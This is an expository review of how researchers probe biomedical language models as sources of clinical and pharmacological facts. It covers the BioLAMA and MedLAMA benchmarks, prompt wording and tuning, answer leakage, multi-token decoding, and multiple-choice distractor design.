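# Testing Biomedical Language Models as Sources of Clinical and Pharmacological Facts

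## What a biomedical knowledge base is, and how a language model might replace one

A biomedical knowledge base is a curated collection of facts about diseases, drugs, genes and symptoms that people and programs can query, check against sources and correct. Building one is slow and expensive because experts must either read papers and enter the facts themselves or check facts that software has extracted from text. A language model, a program that learns to predict words from very large amounts of text, processes much of the same literature during training. Since 2019 researchers have asked whether such a model could answer the same queries from memory.

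To find out which drugs treat influenza, a user of a knowledge base sends a query with a gap in it: (influenza, drug used for treatment, ?). The software finds the entry for influenza, follows the relation "drug used for treatment" and returns every drug that curators have linked to the disease in that way, such as oseltamivir. If they have linked none, the result is empty.

To get a fact from a language model, the user can write a sentence with a blank for the model to fill. Sung, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models be Biomedical Knowledge Bases?*, did this with Bio-LM, a model that other researchers had trained on medical papers. Their prompt (the text given to the model) began as "The standard treatment for patients with influenza is a drug such as", followed by a blank, and they then tuned it by further training. The five top-ranked answers were zanamivir, interferon, peramivir,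 "oseltamivir or peramivir" and doxycycline. Zanamivir, peramivir and oseltamivir are antivirals approved for influenza. Doxycycline is an antibiotic, which does not act on viruses, and interferon, an immune protein, is not a standard treatment. The fourth answer is a phrase rather than a drug name. A user would need to know the subject already to tell which answers are good.

### Triples and the databases that hold them

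Knowledge bases of this kind store each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, as in (hepatitis, has symptom, abdominal pain). The object of one triple can be the subject of another, so a large set of triples forms a network of entities called a knowledge graph. Most medical relations are many-to-many. For example, a disease can have several treatments and a drug can treat several diseases, so the correct answer to a lookup is usually a set.

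Four databases recur in tests of language models. The Comparative Toxicogenomics Database (CTD) records how chemicals, genes and diseases affect one another, and separates triples that curators entered by hand from those that software inferred. The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), from the US National Library of Medicine, joins many medical vocabularies, gives each concept one identifier with all its names attached, and connects concepts through hundreds of relations. Wikidata is a public knowledge base that volunteers edit and that covers every subject, including medicine. PrimeKG merges existing medical resources into one knowledge graph, with separate relations for a drug's indications (the conditions it is approved to treat) and its contraindications (the conditions in which a doctor must not give it).

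### How a masked model fills a blank and a generative model writes an answer

A masked language model learns by restoring hidden words. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) set the pattern that most early medical models followed. BERT reads text as word pieces, which range from whole common words to single letters. The training program picks 15% of the pieces in each passage at random. It replaces 80% of the chosen pieces with a blank marker, swaps 10% for random pieces and leaves 10% as they were. The model then predicts the original piece at each chosen position, using the text on both sides.

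A lookup reuses this procedure. The user puts the blank where the object of the triple would stand, and the model computes a score *s* for every piece in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(*w* | sentence) = exp(*s_w*) / Σ_*v* exp(*s_v*)

Here *w* is one candidate piece and the sum runs over all the pieces *v* in the vocabulary. The most probable piece is the model's first answer, and the next four complete a top-five list. Because the probabilities add up to one, some piece always comes first, even if the training text never mentioned the disease. Each blank holds only one piece. BERT's vocabulary has no entry for naloxone, the drug that reverses opioid overdoses, and splits it into *na*, *lo*, *xon* and *e*. A prompt with naloxone as its answer therefore needs four blanks in a row and a method for filling them together.

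A generative language model, such as those of the GPT, Llama and Qwen families, works from left to right. It gives a text the probability

P(*w*₁, …, *w_N*) = ∏_*t* P(*w_t* | *w*₁, …, *w*_{*t*−1})

which means that it predicts each piece from the pieces before it. To answer a question it picks a next piece, adds it to the text and repeats until it produces a piece that marks the end. Names of any length come out without special treatment, and so do lists. Grading becomes harder, because a free-running answer can mix right and wrong items or wrap them in a sentence.

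Kalo and Fichtel (2022), in *KAMEL*, a test of general facts from Wikidata, dealt with this by putting worked examples before each question. The examples had the same relation as the question and separated their answers with semicolons, so that the model would copy the format. A program then split the reply at the semicolons and compared each part with the recorded objects and their alternative names. In one of their illustrations, Wikidata lists five languages for the actor Natalie Portman, and the reply contains four, three of them right. Its precision (the share of given answers that are right) is 75%, and its recall (the share of recorded answers that it contains) is 60%. The reply "Natalie Portman speaks English and French" would score zero on both measures, though the two languages are on the list. Kalo and Fichtel found such format errors extremely rare, but a generative model's score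 always depends partly on how strict the grading is.

### What the BERT-style medical models were trained on

BERT was trained on general text from English Wikipedia and a collection of books. Researchers who wanted a medical version could either continue training BERT on medical text or start over from random weights and train only on scientific or medical text.

In *BioBERT*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2019) trained BERT further on abstracts from PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, and in some versions on full articles from its companion archive, PubMed Central. In *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings*, Alsentzer, Murphy and colleagues (2019) made the ClinicalBERT models by training BERT or BioBERT further on the notes in MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records. All those notes come from a single hospital, which Alsentzer and colleagues named as a limitation because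 practice differs between institutions.

Three other groups trained models from scratch. Beltagy, Lo and Cohan (2019, *SciBERT*) used full scientific papers, about a fifth of them from computer science. Gu, Tinn and colleagues (2020, *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing*) thought this mix still diluted the medical text, so they trained PubMedBERT only on PubMed abstracts. Lewis, Ott and colleagues (2020, *Pretrained Language Models for Biomedical and Clinical Tasks*) based Bio-LM on the design of RoBERTa, a later general model of the BERT type.

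| Model | Starting point | Training text | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | random settings | Wikipedia (2.5 billion words) and books (0.8 billion) | 30,000 pieces from general text |
| BioBERT | BERT | PubMed abstracts (4.5 billion words); some versions add full articles (13.5 billion) | BERT's |
| ClinicalBERT | BERT or BioBERT | about 2 million hospital notes (0.5 billion words) | BERT's |
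| SciBERT | random settings | 1.14 million papers (3.17 billion pieces), 82% biomedical and 18% computer science | its own, 30,000 pieces, 42% overlap with BERT's |
| PubMedBERT | random settings | 14 million PubMed abstracts (3.2 billion words) | its own, from PubMed |
| Bio-LM | random settings | PubMed abstracts (4.2 billion words) and full articles (9.6 billion); some versions add hospital notes (0.5 billion) | its own, 50,000 pieces, from PubMed |

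The version of Bio-LM that answered the influenza question had no hospital notes in its training.

Researchers disagreed about whether biomedical models need their own vocabulary. Lee and colleagues kept BERT's so that BioBERT would stay interchangeable with it, and argued that word pieces can spell any new word, as when *immunoglobulin* is split into seven. Gu and colleagues replied that such pieces often carry no medical meaning and that the model spends capacity on putting them back together. BERT splits *naloxone* into four pieces and SciBERT splits it into three, while PubMedBERT has a single entry for it. The choice seems to matter less for tasks such as finding disease names in a passage. Beltagy and colleagues trained versions of SciBERT with BERT's vocabulary and with a new one, and measured an average gain of 0.60 points out of 100 from the new one. They suspected that most of SciBERT's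 improvement over BERT came from the scientific text. The vocabulary matters more for lookups, because it determines how many blanks an answer takes up.

### How the idea began, and why medicine looked suitable

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) proposed using language models as databases, although the models were not built for that purpose. They worked with general facts, and they objected to how people fill knowledge bases from text. Software has to find the names in a sentence, work out which mentions refer to the same thing, match each one to an entry and classify the relation between them. Each step tends to need hand-labelled examples and a fixed list of relations, and errors in one step carry over into the next. A language model needs neither the list nor the labelling, and a user can ask it about any relation that a sentence can express.

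To test the idea, Petroni and colleagues built a probe called LAMA (Language Model Analysis). Probing means asking a model for facts the researcher already has, to measure what the model holds. They took triples such as (Dante, born-in, Florence), wrote one sentence template by hand for each relation, and blanked out the object. They counted a model as knowing a fact if it could fill the blank correctly. Each model ranked the same list of about 21,000 candidate words, and the test included only facts whose object was a single word in that list.

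For comparison, they built a knowledge base by running an existing extraction program on sentences known to state the facts, with generous help in matching names to entries. The larger version of BERT did about as well with no training for the task.

Petroni and colleagues regarded this as a lower bound, because better-worded templates might have drawn out more correct answers. They also pointed out that BERT could have answered correctly without anything like understanding, by learning which words tend to occur together. BERT did worst on many-to-many relations, which is a problem for medicine, where such relations are typical.

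Language models were appealing as medical knowledge bases because the medical literature was growing faster than anyone could curate it. Lee and colleagues reported more than 3,000 new peer-reviewed articles a day and 29 million articles in PubMed by January 2019. These articles also provided ample training text. Alghanmi, Espinosa-Anke and Schockaert (2021), in *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Disease Knowledge*, observed that much medical knowledge is not available in structured form, so a model that had learned it from prose might hold facts that no database has. Specialist models were already free to download, and the curated databases could supply questions and answers for testing them. Medical counterparts of LAMA soon followed, including BioLAMA, from Sung and colleagues, and MedLAMA.

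Language models could also help maintain a database instead of replacing it, for example by spotting errors in existing triples. *Prompting as Probing* (2022) separates this use from the study of models as knowledge graphs and describes it as neglected.

### What a usable medical knowledge base must do

To replace a medical knowledge base, a model has to provide what users already get from one, which is more than a good average score.

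A language model used as a biomedical knowledge base has to give correct answers. The answers also have to be complete, because a list of contraindications that omits one can do as much harm as a list with a false entry. Sung and colleagues warned against using the output of the models they tested to recommend drugs without careful inspection.

The answers also have to depend on the subject of the question. When Sung and colleagues prompted Bio-LM for diseases that become more common with exposure to lomefloxacin, it returned hypertension, hepatitis, cancer, asthma and diabetes. For cefditoren it returned the same five in a different order. The two drugs are antibiotics from different families. The list appears to come from the sentence template, so a reader learns nothing about either drug from it, but such answers will sometimes match the database and score as correct.

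Coverage of rare items matters because common ones are easy to look up anywhere. A database stores a rare disease in the same kind of row as a common one, but a language model may recall the rare one less reliably. Petroni and colleagues found that BERT did better on objects that its training text mentioned more often.

A question should get the same answer whichever name the user chooses. Doctors write "myocardial infarction" and patients write "heart attack", but UMLS maps both names to one identifier and so to one set of facts. A language model receives a different string of word pieces for each name, so testers have to measure whether its answers match.

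Users must also be able to tell when no answer exists. A database query can return nothing, though that may only mean that nobody has entered the fact yet. A masked model always ranks some answer first, even when none is correct. A low probability might serve as a warning, since Petroni and colleagues found that BERT's predictions were more often right when it gave them a high probability, but they tested it on general facts.

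Users need a source for each answer so that they can judge it. A curated triple can include a reference to the paper that supports it. Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, none of which is linked to a document, so even a correct answer about a dose or an interaction comes without a source to check it against.

Finally, a knowledge base must be correctable, because medical facts change. A curator can change one row without affecting the rest. Gu and colleagues downloaded the training text for PubMedBERT in February 2020, so the model cannot contain the fact that nirmatrelvir is used to treat COVID-19. US regulators first authorised that use in December 2021. Adding this fact would mean training the model further or editing its parameters directly, then checking that it had not lost other facts.

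## Choosing the facts and turning them into test questions

A language model's score in a probing test depends partly on which triples the researchers take from the database and how they word the questions. BioLAMA, which Sung and colleagues built in 2021, is a good example because they documented most of their choices. It has 49,036 triples covering 36 relations.

### Selecting the triples

Sung and colleagues used versions of CTD, UMLS and Wikidata from late 2020 to April 2021. From CTD they kept only the hand-curated triples. A wrong triple causes a test to mark a correct answer wrong and an incorrect one right. Hand curation makes such triples rarer but does not remove them all. For example, PrimeKG lists the blood thinner fondaparinux as contraindicated in heparin-induced thrombocytopenia, a dangerous reaction to another blood thinner, although fondaparinux is a standard treatment for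 that reaction. *Aligning Multimodal Patient Evidence with Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Clinical LLMs* (2026) traced this error by comparing the graph with prescriptions from 183,950 hospital admissions.

UMLS alone had 974 relations, and domain experts picked the 16 they considered most important. Across all sources, Sung and colleagues dropped relations with fewer than 500 triples. Most of these were of little use, such as CTD's "affects methylation", or too complicated to ask about, such as Wikidata's "positive therapeutic predictor". They also capped each relation at 2,000 triples, which keeps a few very large relations from filling the test. This left 22,017 triples in 15 relations from CTD, 21,164 in 16 relations from UMLS and 5,855 in 5 relations from Wikidata.

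More than half of the CTD relations concern what a chemical does to a protein or to the RNA that codes for it. Much of BioLAMA is therefore closer to laboratory pharmacology than to a prescriber's questions. Sung and colleagues calculate the headline score by averaging over the relations in each source and then over the three sources, so Wikidata accounts for a third of the score despite supplying only 12% of the triples. A Wikidata question about a disease's symptoms counts nearly eight times as much as a CTD question about which diseases a chemical treats.

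Some answers are far more common than others. If "pain" were the recorded symptom of half the diseases, a model could score well by always answering "pain". Sung and colleagues therefore found the fifth most common answer in each relation and removed triples with more common answers until no answer occurred more often than the fifth. This reduced the problem, but the most common answer in the finished test still accounts for an average of 11% of the triples in a CTD relation and 10% in a UMLS relation.

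Finally, they split each relation's triples 40:10:50. The first part is for training, because some methods learn the best prompt from examples. The second is for choosing between versions of a prompt, and the third, about 24,500 triples in total, is for testing. If researchers tuned and tested on the same triples, a prompt could score well just by absorbing the answers. Even with the split, a tuned prompt can learn which answers are common, because a relation's training and test triples share many of them.

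### MedLAMA, a second test from the same year

Meng, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Rewire-then-Probe*, built MedLAMA from UMLS alone, independently of BioLAMA and at about the same time. They went through the 818 types of relation in UMLS by hand and removed those with too few triples and those that only organise the vocabulary, such as links between a category and its members. They also removed entries whose names are not ordinary language, such as t(8;21)(q22;q22), the notation for an exchange of material between chromosomes 8 and 21, which models built for natural text can hardly interpret. They then drew 1,000 questions at random from each of the 19 remaining relations.

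| | BioLAMA | MedLAMA |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | CTD, UMLS, Wikidata | UMLS |
| Relations | 36 | 19 |
| Size | 49,036 triples | 19,000 questions |
| Right answers per question | one or more | up to 10, average 2.3 |
| Answers that are a single word piece | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| Guard against answers in the question | drops every triple whose subject contains the object | separate hard subset |
| Training portion | 40% | none |

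Meng and colleagues deliberately left out a training portion, arguing that tuning a prompt amounts to fitting a small extra model, which can learn the distribution of the answers instead of drawing out what the language model already holds. The two tests share no questions and only one relation, "may treat".

Neither test covers contraindications. Sung and colleagues wrote a prompt for them ("[X] has contraindicated drugs such as [Y]"), but the relation is not among the final 36, and none of MedLAMA's 19 relations is equivalent. A model's score on either test is therefore no evidence about whether it knows who must not take a drug.

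### Answers that leak, run long or come in groups

Some questions contain their own answer. A model asked to link "iron deficiency" to the right substance can copy "iron" from the subject without any medical knowledge. Sung and colleagues therefore discarded every triple whose object appears in the name of its subject. By their count, 12.81% of the triples in LAMA, the earlier test of general facts, have this flaw.

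Their rule removes a question only when the full answer appears in the name of its subject. BioLAMA includes a relation between diseases and genes, and for DICER1 syndrome Bio-LM's first answer was "DICER1 gene". That phrase does not occur in "DICER1 syndrome", so the rule keeps the question. The model may know the gene, or it may have added "gene" to the first word of the disease's name. Its first answer for gangliosidosis GM1 was "GM1 gene", which suggests copying, because GM1 is the fatty molecule that builds up in this disease and the gene at fault is GLB1.

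Meng and colleagues went further when they built MedLAMA's hard subset. They first removed questions in which more than a tenth of the right answers appear in full in the question. This filter catches the question of which disease "Dengue virus live antigen CYD serotype 1", part of a vaccine, may prevent, because the answer is "Dengue". They then compared each question with its answers using ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed, and removed every question that scored above 0.1. This catches the question of what magnesium chloride may prevent, because the answer, magnesium deficiency, shares one word with it.

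Leakage can make a large difference to a weak model. Meng and colleagues measured Acc@10, the share of questions for which a correct answer is among the model's first ten. On the hard subset, which filters out word overlap, Acc@10 fell from 6.96% to 3.27% for BERT and from 24.31% to 21.74% for PubMedBERT, which was trained only on medical abstracts. But the filter also removes real medical facts that a knowledge base should contain, such as magnesium as a treatment for magnesium deficiency. Such overlap is common because many medical names describe what they refer to. A test without it therefore measures memory more fairly but is less representative of the facts that users look up.

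Only 2.2% of the answers in BioLAMA are a single word piece, and the average answer has 4.52, so LAMA's single-word rule would have removed nearly the whole test. Sung and colleagues instead allowed names of up to 10 pieces, which covers 90% of the names in their sources. They noted that a higher limit would include more facts but make the questions harder to answer.

The excluded tenth probably contains a disproportionate share of narrowly defined conditions, such as "hyperlipidemia due to hepatic triglyceride lipase deficiency", because these tend to have the longest names. Sung and colleagues counted pieces with BERT's vocabulary, so the same question can be easier for a model such as Bio-LM, whose medical vocabulary often splits a name into fewer pieces.

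A medical question usually has several right answers, so Sung and colleagues merged triples that share a subject and a relation. For example, COVID-19 and "symptoms" form one question, with headache, cough, fever and others as accepted answers. Without merging, a model that answered "cough" would be marked wrong whenever the tested triple contained "fever". Sung and colleagues scored a question as correct if any of the model's first *k* answers was accepted (Acc@1 and Acc@5).

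This scoring is lenient, since naming one symptom out of eight gets the same score as naming all eight. It also gets more lenient as the list grows. Some UMLS questions have hundreds of right answers, and a model could name one with little knowledge, so Meng and colleagues allowed no more than ten answers per question. Neither test measures whether a model's answer is complete.

### Wording the prompt

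A template turns the triple (hepatitis, has symptom, abdominal pain) into a prompt. Sung and colleagues wrote one sentence for each relation, with a slot for the subject and a blank for the object. The symptom template is "[X] has symptoms such as [Y]", so the model receives "Hepatitis has symptoms such as" followed by a blank. "Abdominal pain" counts as correct, as does any other symptom on the merged list.

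Some of BioLAMA's templates do not express the relation they stand for:

| Fact in the database | BioLAMA's prompt |
|---|---|
| CTD: the chemical is a therapy for the disease | [X] prevents diseases such as [Y]. |
| UMLS: the drug may treat the disease (disease as subject) | The most widely used drug for preventing [X] is [Y]. |
| UMLS: the drug may treat the disease (drug as subject) | [X] treats [Y]. |
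| UMLS: the drug may prevent the disease | [X] treats [Y]. |
| Wikidata: the drug treats the condition | [X] has effects on diseases such as [Y]. |

A model that took the first sentence literally would name diseases that the chemical prevents, and lose points for it. The two UMLS relations that share a prompt have a worse problem. Aspirin treats pain and helps to prevent heart attacks, but a masked model given "Aspirin treats" and a blank will return the same list for both relations, whichever answers the database counts as correct.

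The mismatch probably comes from how Sung and colleagues chose the templates. They wrote several for each relation with help from domain experts and kept the one that scored best on the 10% of triples set aside for such choices. This favours the template that elicits the most recorded answers, even if its meaning differs slightly from the relation. A higher score then reflects how closely the template matches the model's training text, which is different from knowledge of the fact.

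Meng and colleagues stayed closer to the wording of UMLS. Their templates "[X] might treat [Y]" and "[X] may be able to prevent [Y]" distinguish treatment from prevention. Other templates, such as "[X] is associated morphology of [Y]", follow the database's wording but are awkward English, and sentences like that are rare in the medical papers used to train models.

### Blanks or multiple choice

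The same triple can become a multiple-choice question, such as "Which of these is a symptom of hepatitis: abdominal pain, double vision, hearing loss, sneezing or toothache?" The model then has to pick the answer from a list instead of producing it, and random guessing scores 20%.

A blank gives the model no hint, so a correct answer is better evidence that the model can supply the fact when a user asks. But correct answers can come in forms that are hard to grade. When Sung and colleagues prompted Bio-LM for the symptoms of pulmonary tuberculosis, two of its first five answers were "hemoptysis" and "haemoptysis", the American and British spellings of the same symptom (coughing up blood). dmis-lab's *BioLAMA*, the public release of the data and code, includes a demonstration with liver cancer in which the third answer is "jaundice and ascites". Both are signs of the disease (ascites is fluid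 in the abdomen), but the combined phrase will not match a database that stores them separately.

Multiple choice removes these problems because the options fix the wording. There are two common ways to read the model's choice. It can pick a letter, or the tester can append each option to the same opening words and see which one the model finds most probable. Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *LABEL*, a study of drug facts from PrimeKG, used the second way for part of their work. For contraindications the opening was "X is a drug that must not be given to patients who have", with the drug's name in place of X. They gave an option made of the pieces *w*₁, …, *w_n* the score

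score = (1/*n*) Σ_*i* log P(*w_i* | opening, *w*₁, …, *w*_{*i*−1})

and took the option with the highest score as the answer. Every logarithm of a probability is zero or negative, so a plain sum would fall with each additional piece and long disease names would tend to lose. Dividing by *n* corrects for that.

Multiple-choice questions overstate what a model can do unaided, and Rayeed and colleagues call the format an upper bound on free recall. Their companion study, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) in *CLADE*, shows how large the difference can be. They gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-7B, OLMo 2 7B and Granite 3.1 8B) a passage that named the right disease. With options, the models answered 72% to 77% of the questions correctly. Without options, they answered 20% to 25% correctly on a sample of 40 of the same questions. Part of the gap arises because the models declined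 to answer far more often when they had to write the name themselves. The passage named the right disease in both cases, so the difference has to come largely from the format. Scores from the two formats are therefore not comparable, even for the same model and the same facts.

### Where the wrong options come from

The simplest method is to draw the wrong options at random from the answers to other questions about the same relation. In *LABEL*, Rayeed and colleagues paired each true disease with four such diseases and checked that none of them was linked to the drug in their sample. With about 600 diseases to draw from and only a few true ones per drug, they estimated a chance of about 1% that a "wrong" option was an unrecorded right one. Random options are therefore unlikely to be correct, but they are often easy to rule out. For example, someone who knows only that hepatitis affects the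 liver can rule out hearing loss and sneezing.

A test is harder when the wrong options are closely related to the answer. An ontology, a hierarchy that sorts concepts into broader and narrower classes, can supply these options. Two classes under the same parent are siblings, and they make plausible wrong options for each other because they share most of their properties. The method needs a well-branched hierarchy. *Evaluating the Fitness of Ontologies for the Task of Question Generation* (2025) tried it on several ontologies and got no multiple-choice questions from one on geography, because none of its classes shared a parent.

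For *CLADE*, and for a second part of *LABEL*, Rayeed and colleagues chose the wrong answers using the disease ontology MONDO. They took siblings of the true disease first, then its cousins (other grandchildren of the same grandparent), and random diseases only when both ran out. They also added a sixth option, "Not enough information to tell". In 481 of the 856 questions, all four wrong diseases were siblings or cousins, and this share ranged from about a third to 85% between groups of questions. Comparing the groups on all their questions would have mixed the difficulty of the options with the difficulty of the facts, so the main analysis in *CLADE* uses only the 481.

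Wrong options that are closely related to the correct answer can lower models' scores. In *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation* (2025), Yang, Deng and colleagues replaced only the wrong options in six sets of medical exam questions. They started from the medical terms in a question and moved from neighbour to neighbour through the knowledge graph PrimeKG, staying close in meaning to the question and its answer but avoiding the answer itself. A language model, DeepSeek V3, then turned these paths into new wrong options. Average accuracy fell from 67.02% to 56.92% for DeepSeek V3 and from 71.53% to 61.16% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On MedXpert, the hardest of the six sets, the new options made the questions easier for every model, presumably because the original wrong options were better than the generated ones.

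However, accuracy may drop either because the new options are more plausible or because some of them are also correct. Options closely related to the correct answer are more likely to be correct than random ones, because a drug that treats one disease often treats related diseases. In the hepatitis question, replacing sneezing and hearing loss with other kinds of pain would make the options harder to tell apart, but one of the new options might be joint pain, which is also a symptom of hepatitis.

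Rayeed and colleagues tried to keep right answers out of the wrong options in *CLADE* by excluding broader and narrower versions of the correct disease and any other disease that PrimeKG links to the drug in the same way, but some still got through. PrimeKG lists the antibiotic moxifloxacin as a treatment for *Klebsiella* pneumonia. The wrong options included Legionnaires' disease, which doctors also treat with moxifloxacin, and "pneumonia caused by gram negative bacteria", which includes *Klebsiella* pneumonia. When the prompt contained a passage that mentioned only pneumonia, all five models chose one of these two options and scored zero.

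A question about the antibiotic ciprofloxacin has a similar flaw. Patients with myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, must not take the drug. PrimeKG attaches this contraindication to "adult-onset myasthenia gravis", and one of the wrong options was "myasthenia gravis with thymus hyperplasia". Rayeed and colleagues wanted a question that models could not answer from general knowledge of the danger. But the danger applies to myasthenia gravis as a whole, so a doctor would avoid the drug in both groups. A model that picks the "wrong" option has missed a detail of how PrimeKG records the fact, but its answer would not have put a patient at risk.

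*CLADE* includes a comparison that helps to show how much of the added difficulty is of this kind. Qwen2.5-7B was tested on the same 410 facts twice, choosing first from the true disease's family, which usually had more than a dozen members, and then from an equally long list of the true disease and random ones. When only the disease under test counted as correct, the model scored 18.3% on the family lists and 30.5% on the random lists. When any disease that PrimeKG links to the drug in the same way counted, it scored 35.9% and 34.9%, so almost all of the difference between the lists disappeared.

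Comparing random wrong options with closely related ones works only if the facts tested stay the same. In *LABEL*, Qwen2.5-7B picked the right indication for 50.8% of drugs when the wrong options were random and 56.0% when they were closely related. The higher score does not mean that the related options were easier to rule out, because the two question sets cover different facts and only the second let the model decline to answer.

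Testers who want hard options therefore have to check them one by one. *Tracing Multilingual Knowledge Acquisition Dynamics in Domain Adaptation* (2025), a study of English and Japanese medical text, provides a 0-to-3 scale for this. A wrong option gets 3 if it could mislead an expert and 1 if a reader could dismiss it without medical knowledge. An option that turns out to be correct gets 0.

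## Getting answers out of BERT-style models

To test a masked language model with a fill-in-the-blank sentence, a tester has to decide how to word the sentence, how the model fills the blank and how to extract an answer. Each choice affects the score. BioBERT, for example, has a correct answer among its top ten answers for 3% of MedLAMA's questions under one method and 15% under another.

### Written prompts and names that need several blanks

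The simplest method is to use prompts written by experts, as Sung and colleagues did for BioLAMA. It needs no training triples, but small changes in wording matter a great deal. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021) showed this for general facts in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*. When BERT had to fill in the blank after "[X] has the position of", it answered "bishop" for 9.5% of the people in the test. Adding "a" to the end of the prompt raised this to 50.9%. "Bishop" was the correct answer for 27.3%.

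Medical names add a second difficulty, because most of them take up several blanks. *X-FACTR* (Jiang, Anastasopoulos and colleagues, 2020), a test of general facts in 23 languages, compared three ways of filling a row of blanks, illustrated with the prompt "Barack Obama is a … by profession", with three blanks in the gap.

| Order of filling | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | The model picks the likeliest piece for each blank without seeing its other choices | "United of president" |
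| Left to right | The model fills one blank, then predicts the next with that piece in view | "United State President" |
| By confidence | The model fills the blank it is surest of, then recomputes the others | "minister of cabinet" ("cabinet" first, "of" last) |

The tester does not know in advance how many blanks the answer needs. Jiang and colleagues therefore ran each English prompt with one blank, then two, and so on up to five. They kept the version with the highest total

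v(*m*) = Σ_*k* log *c_k*

where *m* is the number of blanks and *c_k* is the probability of the piece in blank *k*. As with multiple-choice options, a plain sum favours short answers. Dividing by *m*, the usual correction, made the results worse, however: English accuracy fell from about 13.7% to 8.6%.

Much of the error comes from choosing the wrong number of blanks. When Jiang and colleagues supplied the right number, the accuracy of a multilingual version of BERT rose by 75% on average across languages. Their more elaborate ways of filling blanks involved a trade-off. The method that worked best for long names raised English accuracy on answers of several pieces from 5.57% to 11.06%, but accuracy on single-piece answers fell from 22.40% to 9.29% because the model chose longer phrases too often. For example, when asked what language the singer Enrique Iglesias communicated in, the model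 changed its answer from "Spanish" to "his own words".

For BioLAMA, Sung and colleagues had the models fill up to ten blanks in order of confidence and kept the five best candidates. They let the models produce any string instead of choosing from a list of medical names, to see what the models could supply unaided. With the written prompts, Bio-LM's first answer was correct for 5.72% of questions, and one of its first five was correct for 14.03%.

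### OptiPrompt: learning the prompt from triples

Because wording matters so much, a program can be used to search for the best prompt. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, searched for words that led a model to the right answers on a set of training triples. For a person's citizenship, it produced "[X] m³ badminton pieces internationally representing", followed by the blank. Such a prompt is no easier to interpret than a string of numbers, so Zhong and colleagues dropped the requirement that a prompt consist of words.

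Their method, OptiPrompt, makes use of the way a masked model reads text. The model first converts each word piece into a vector, which in the smaller version of BERT is a list of 768 numbers. OptiPrompt puts vectors that need not correspond to any word between the subject and the blank:

prompt = [X] [V]₁ [V]₂ … [V]_*m* blank

A program learns a separate set of vectors for each relation:

1. It starts from a written prompt. For "[X] is … citizen", with the blank in the middle, [V]₁ starts as the vector of "is" and [V]₂ as the vector of "citizen".
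2. It inserts the subject of a training triple and computes the probability that the model gives to the recorded object.
3. It changes the numbers in the [V] vectors slightly to raise that probability, and leaves the model's own parameters alone.
4. It repeats this for all the relation's training triples, ten times over.

The quantity it tries to make as small as possible is

L = −(1/|D|) Σ_(*s*,*o*) log P(blank = *o* | prompt with subject *s*)

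where D is the set of training pairs of subject *s* and object *o*. A high probability for the right object makes the loss L small.

Sung and colleagues adapted the method to objects of several pieces and trained it on BioLAMA's training portion. The effect on Bio-LM was uneven:

| BioLAMA source | Written prompts (Acc@1 / Acc@5) | OptiPrompt (Acc@1 / Acc@5) |
|---|---|---|
| CTD | 1.77 / 7.30 | 2.99 / 10.19 |
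| UMLS | 3.44 / 8.88 | 8.25 / 20.19 |
| Wikidata | 11.97 / 25.92 | 10.60 / 25.15 |
| Average | 5.72 / 14.03 | 7.28 / 18.51 |

Most of the gain comes from UMLS, and on Wikidata the learned prompts did slightly worse than the written ones. They lost accuracy mainly on relations for which the experts had already written a good prompt. Acc@1 for a disease's symptoms in Wikidata dropped from 16.30% to 12.98%, and for the UMLS relation "may treat" from 10.69% to 8.79%. The training portions were small (289 examples for the Wikidata symptoms), so the learned vectors may have overfitted.

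The largest gains are on relations where the written prompt had failed almost completely. For "gene mapped to disease", Bio-LM's Acc@1 rose from 0.00% to 14.44%. Bio-LM could already name genes before tuning. With the same written prompt, "[X] has a genetic association with", it scored 1.89% at Acc@1 and 9.02% at Acc@5 on another UMLS relation, "disease has associated gene". The difference between the two relations probably lies in how UMLS writes the answers. In MedLAMA, which draws on the same database, the answers to the mapped-gene questions have the form "RUNX1 Gene". After tuning, Bio-LM's answers took that form too, as in "WT1 gene". Part of what OptiPrompt learned here may be to add the word "gene". That is neither a medical fact nor a guess, and a user who typed the written prompt would have accepted "WT1".

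### Whether learned prompts extract knowledge or supply it

Researchers disagree about where the extra correct answers from tuned prompts come from. Some argue that they come from the language model, because the test triples do not appear in the data used to tune the prompt. Learning that Dante was born in Florence reveals nothing about where John Donne was born, they reason, so if a tuned prompt brings out Donne's birthplace, the fact must already have been in the model.

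Zhong and colleagues, who invented OptiPrompt, showed that this argument fails for many relations. They first tried to answer LAMA's questions about general facts using only the training triples and no language model. When they always gave each relation's most common answer, they were right for 17.3% of the facts. A simple classifier that also used the words in the subject's name was right for 24.6%. For example, it could learn from other cars in the training triples that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala.

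They then ran OptiPrompt on a copy of BERT whose parameters they had reset to random numbers. This model holds no facts, yet the learned prompts got correct answers from it on 19.9% of the questions, compared with 50.8% for the trained BERT. Nearly all of the random model's correct answers came from prompts that made it give the most common answer every time.

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, drew a harsher conclusion. They hid the subject of each question and measured how far the distribution of BERT's answers was from that of the correct answers in LAMA. They used KL divergence, which is smaller when two distributions are more alike. Hand-written prompts had a divergence of 12.27 and, with the subject included, answered 30.36% of questions correctly. AutoPrompt's prompts had a divergence of 10.27 and answered 40.36% correctly. The more accurate prompts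 therefore produced answers closer to the correct distribution even without a subject.

The prompt that scored best could have the wrong meaning. When BERT was tested on where people worked, "[X] was born in" scored 40.25% and "[X] used to work in" scored 11.01%. BERT may well have learned something about those people that helps it answer, but the higher-scoring prompt is about where they were born rather than where they worked.

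Both sides have some support in a further analysis by Zhong and colleagues. They divided LAMA into facts that a model trained only on the triples could predict, and all other facts:

| Prompts for BERT | 10,546 predictable facts | 23,493 other facts |
|---|---|---|
| Written | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6% | 33.0% |

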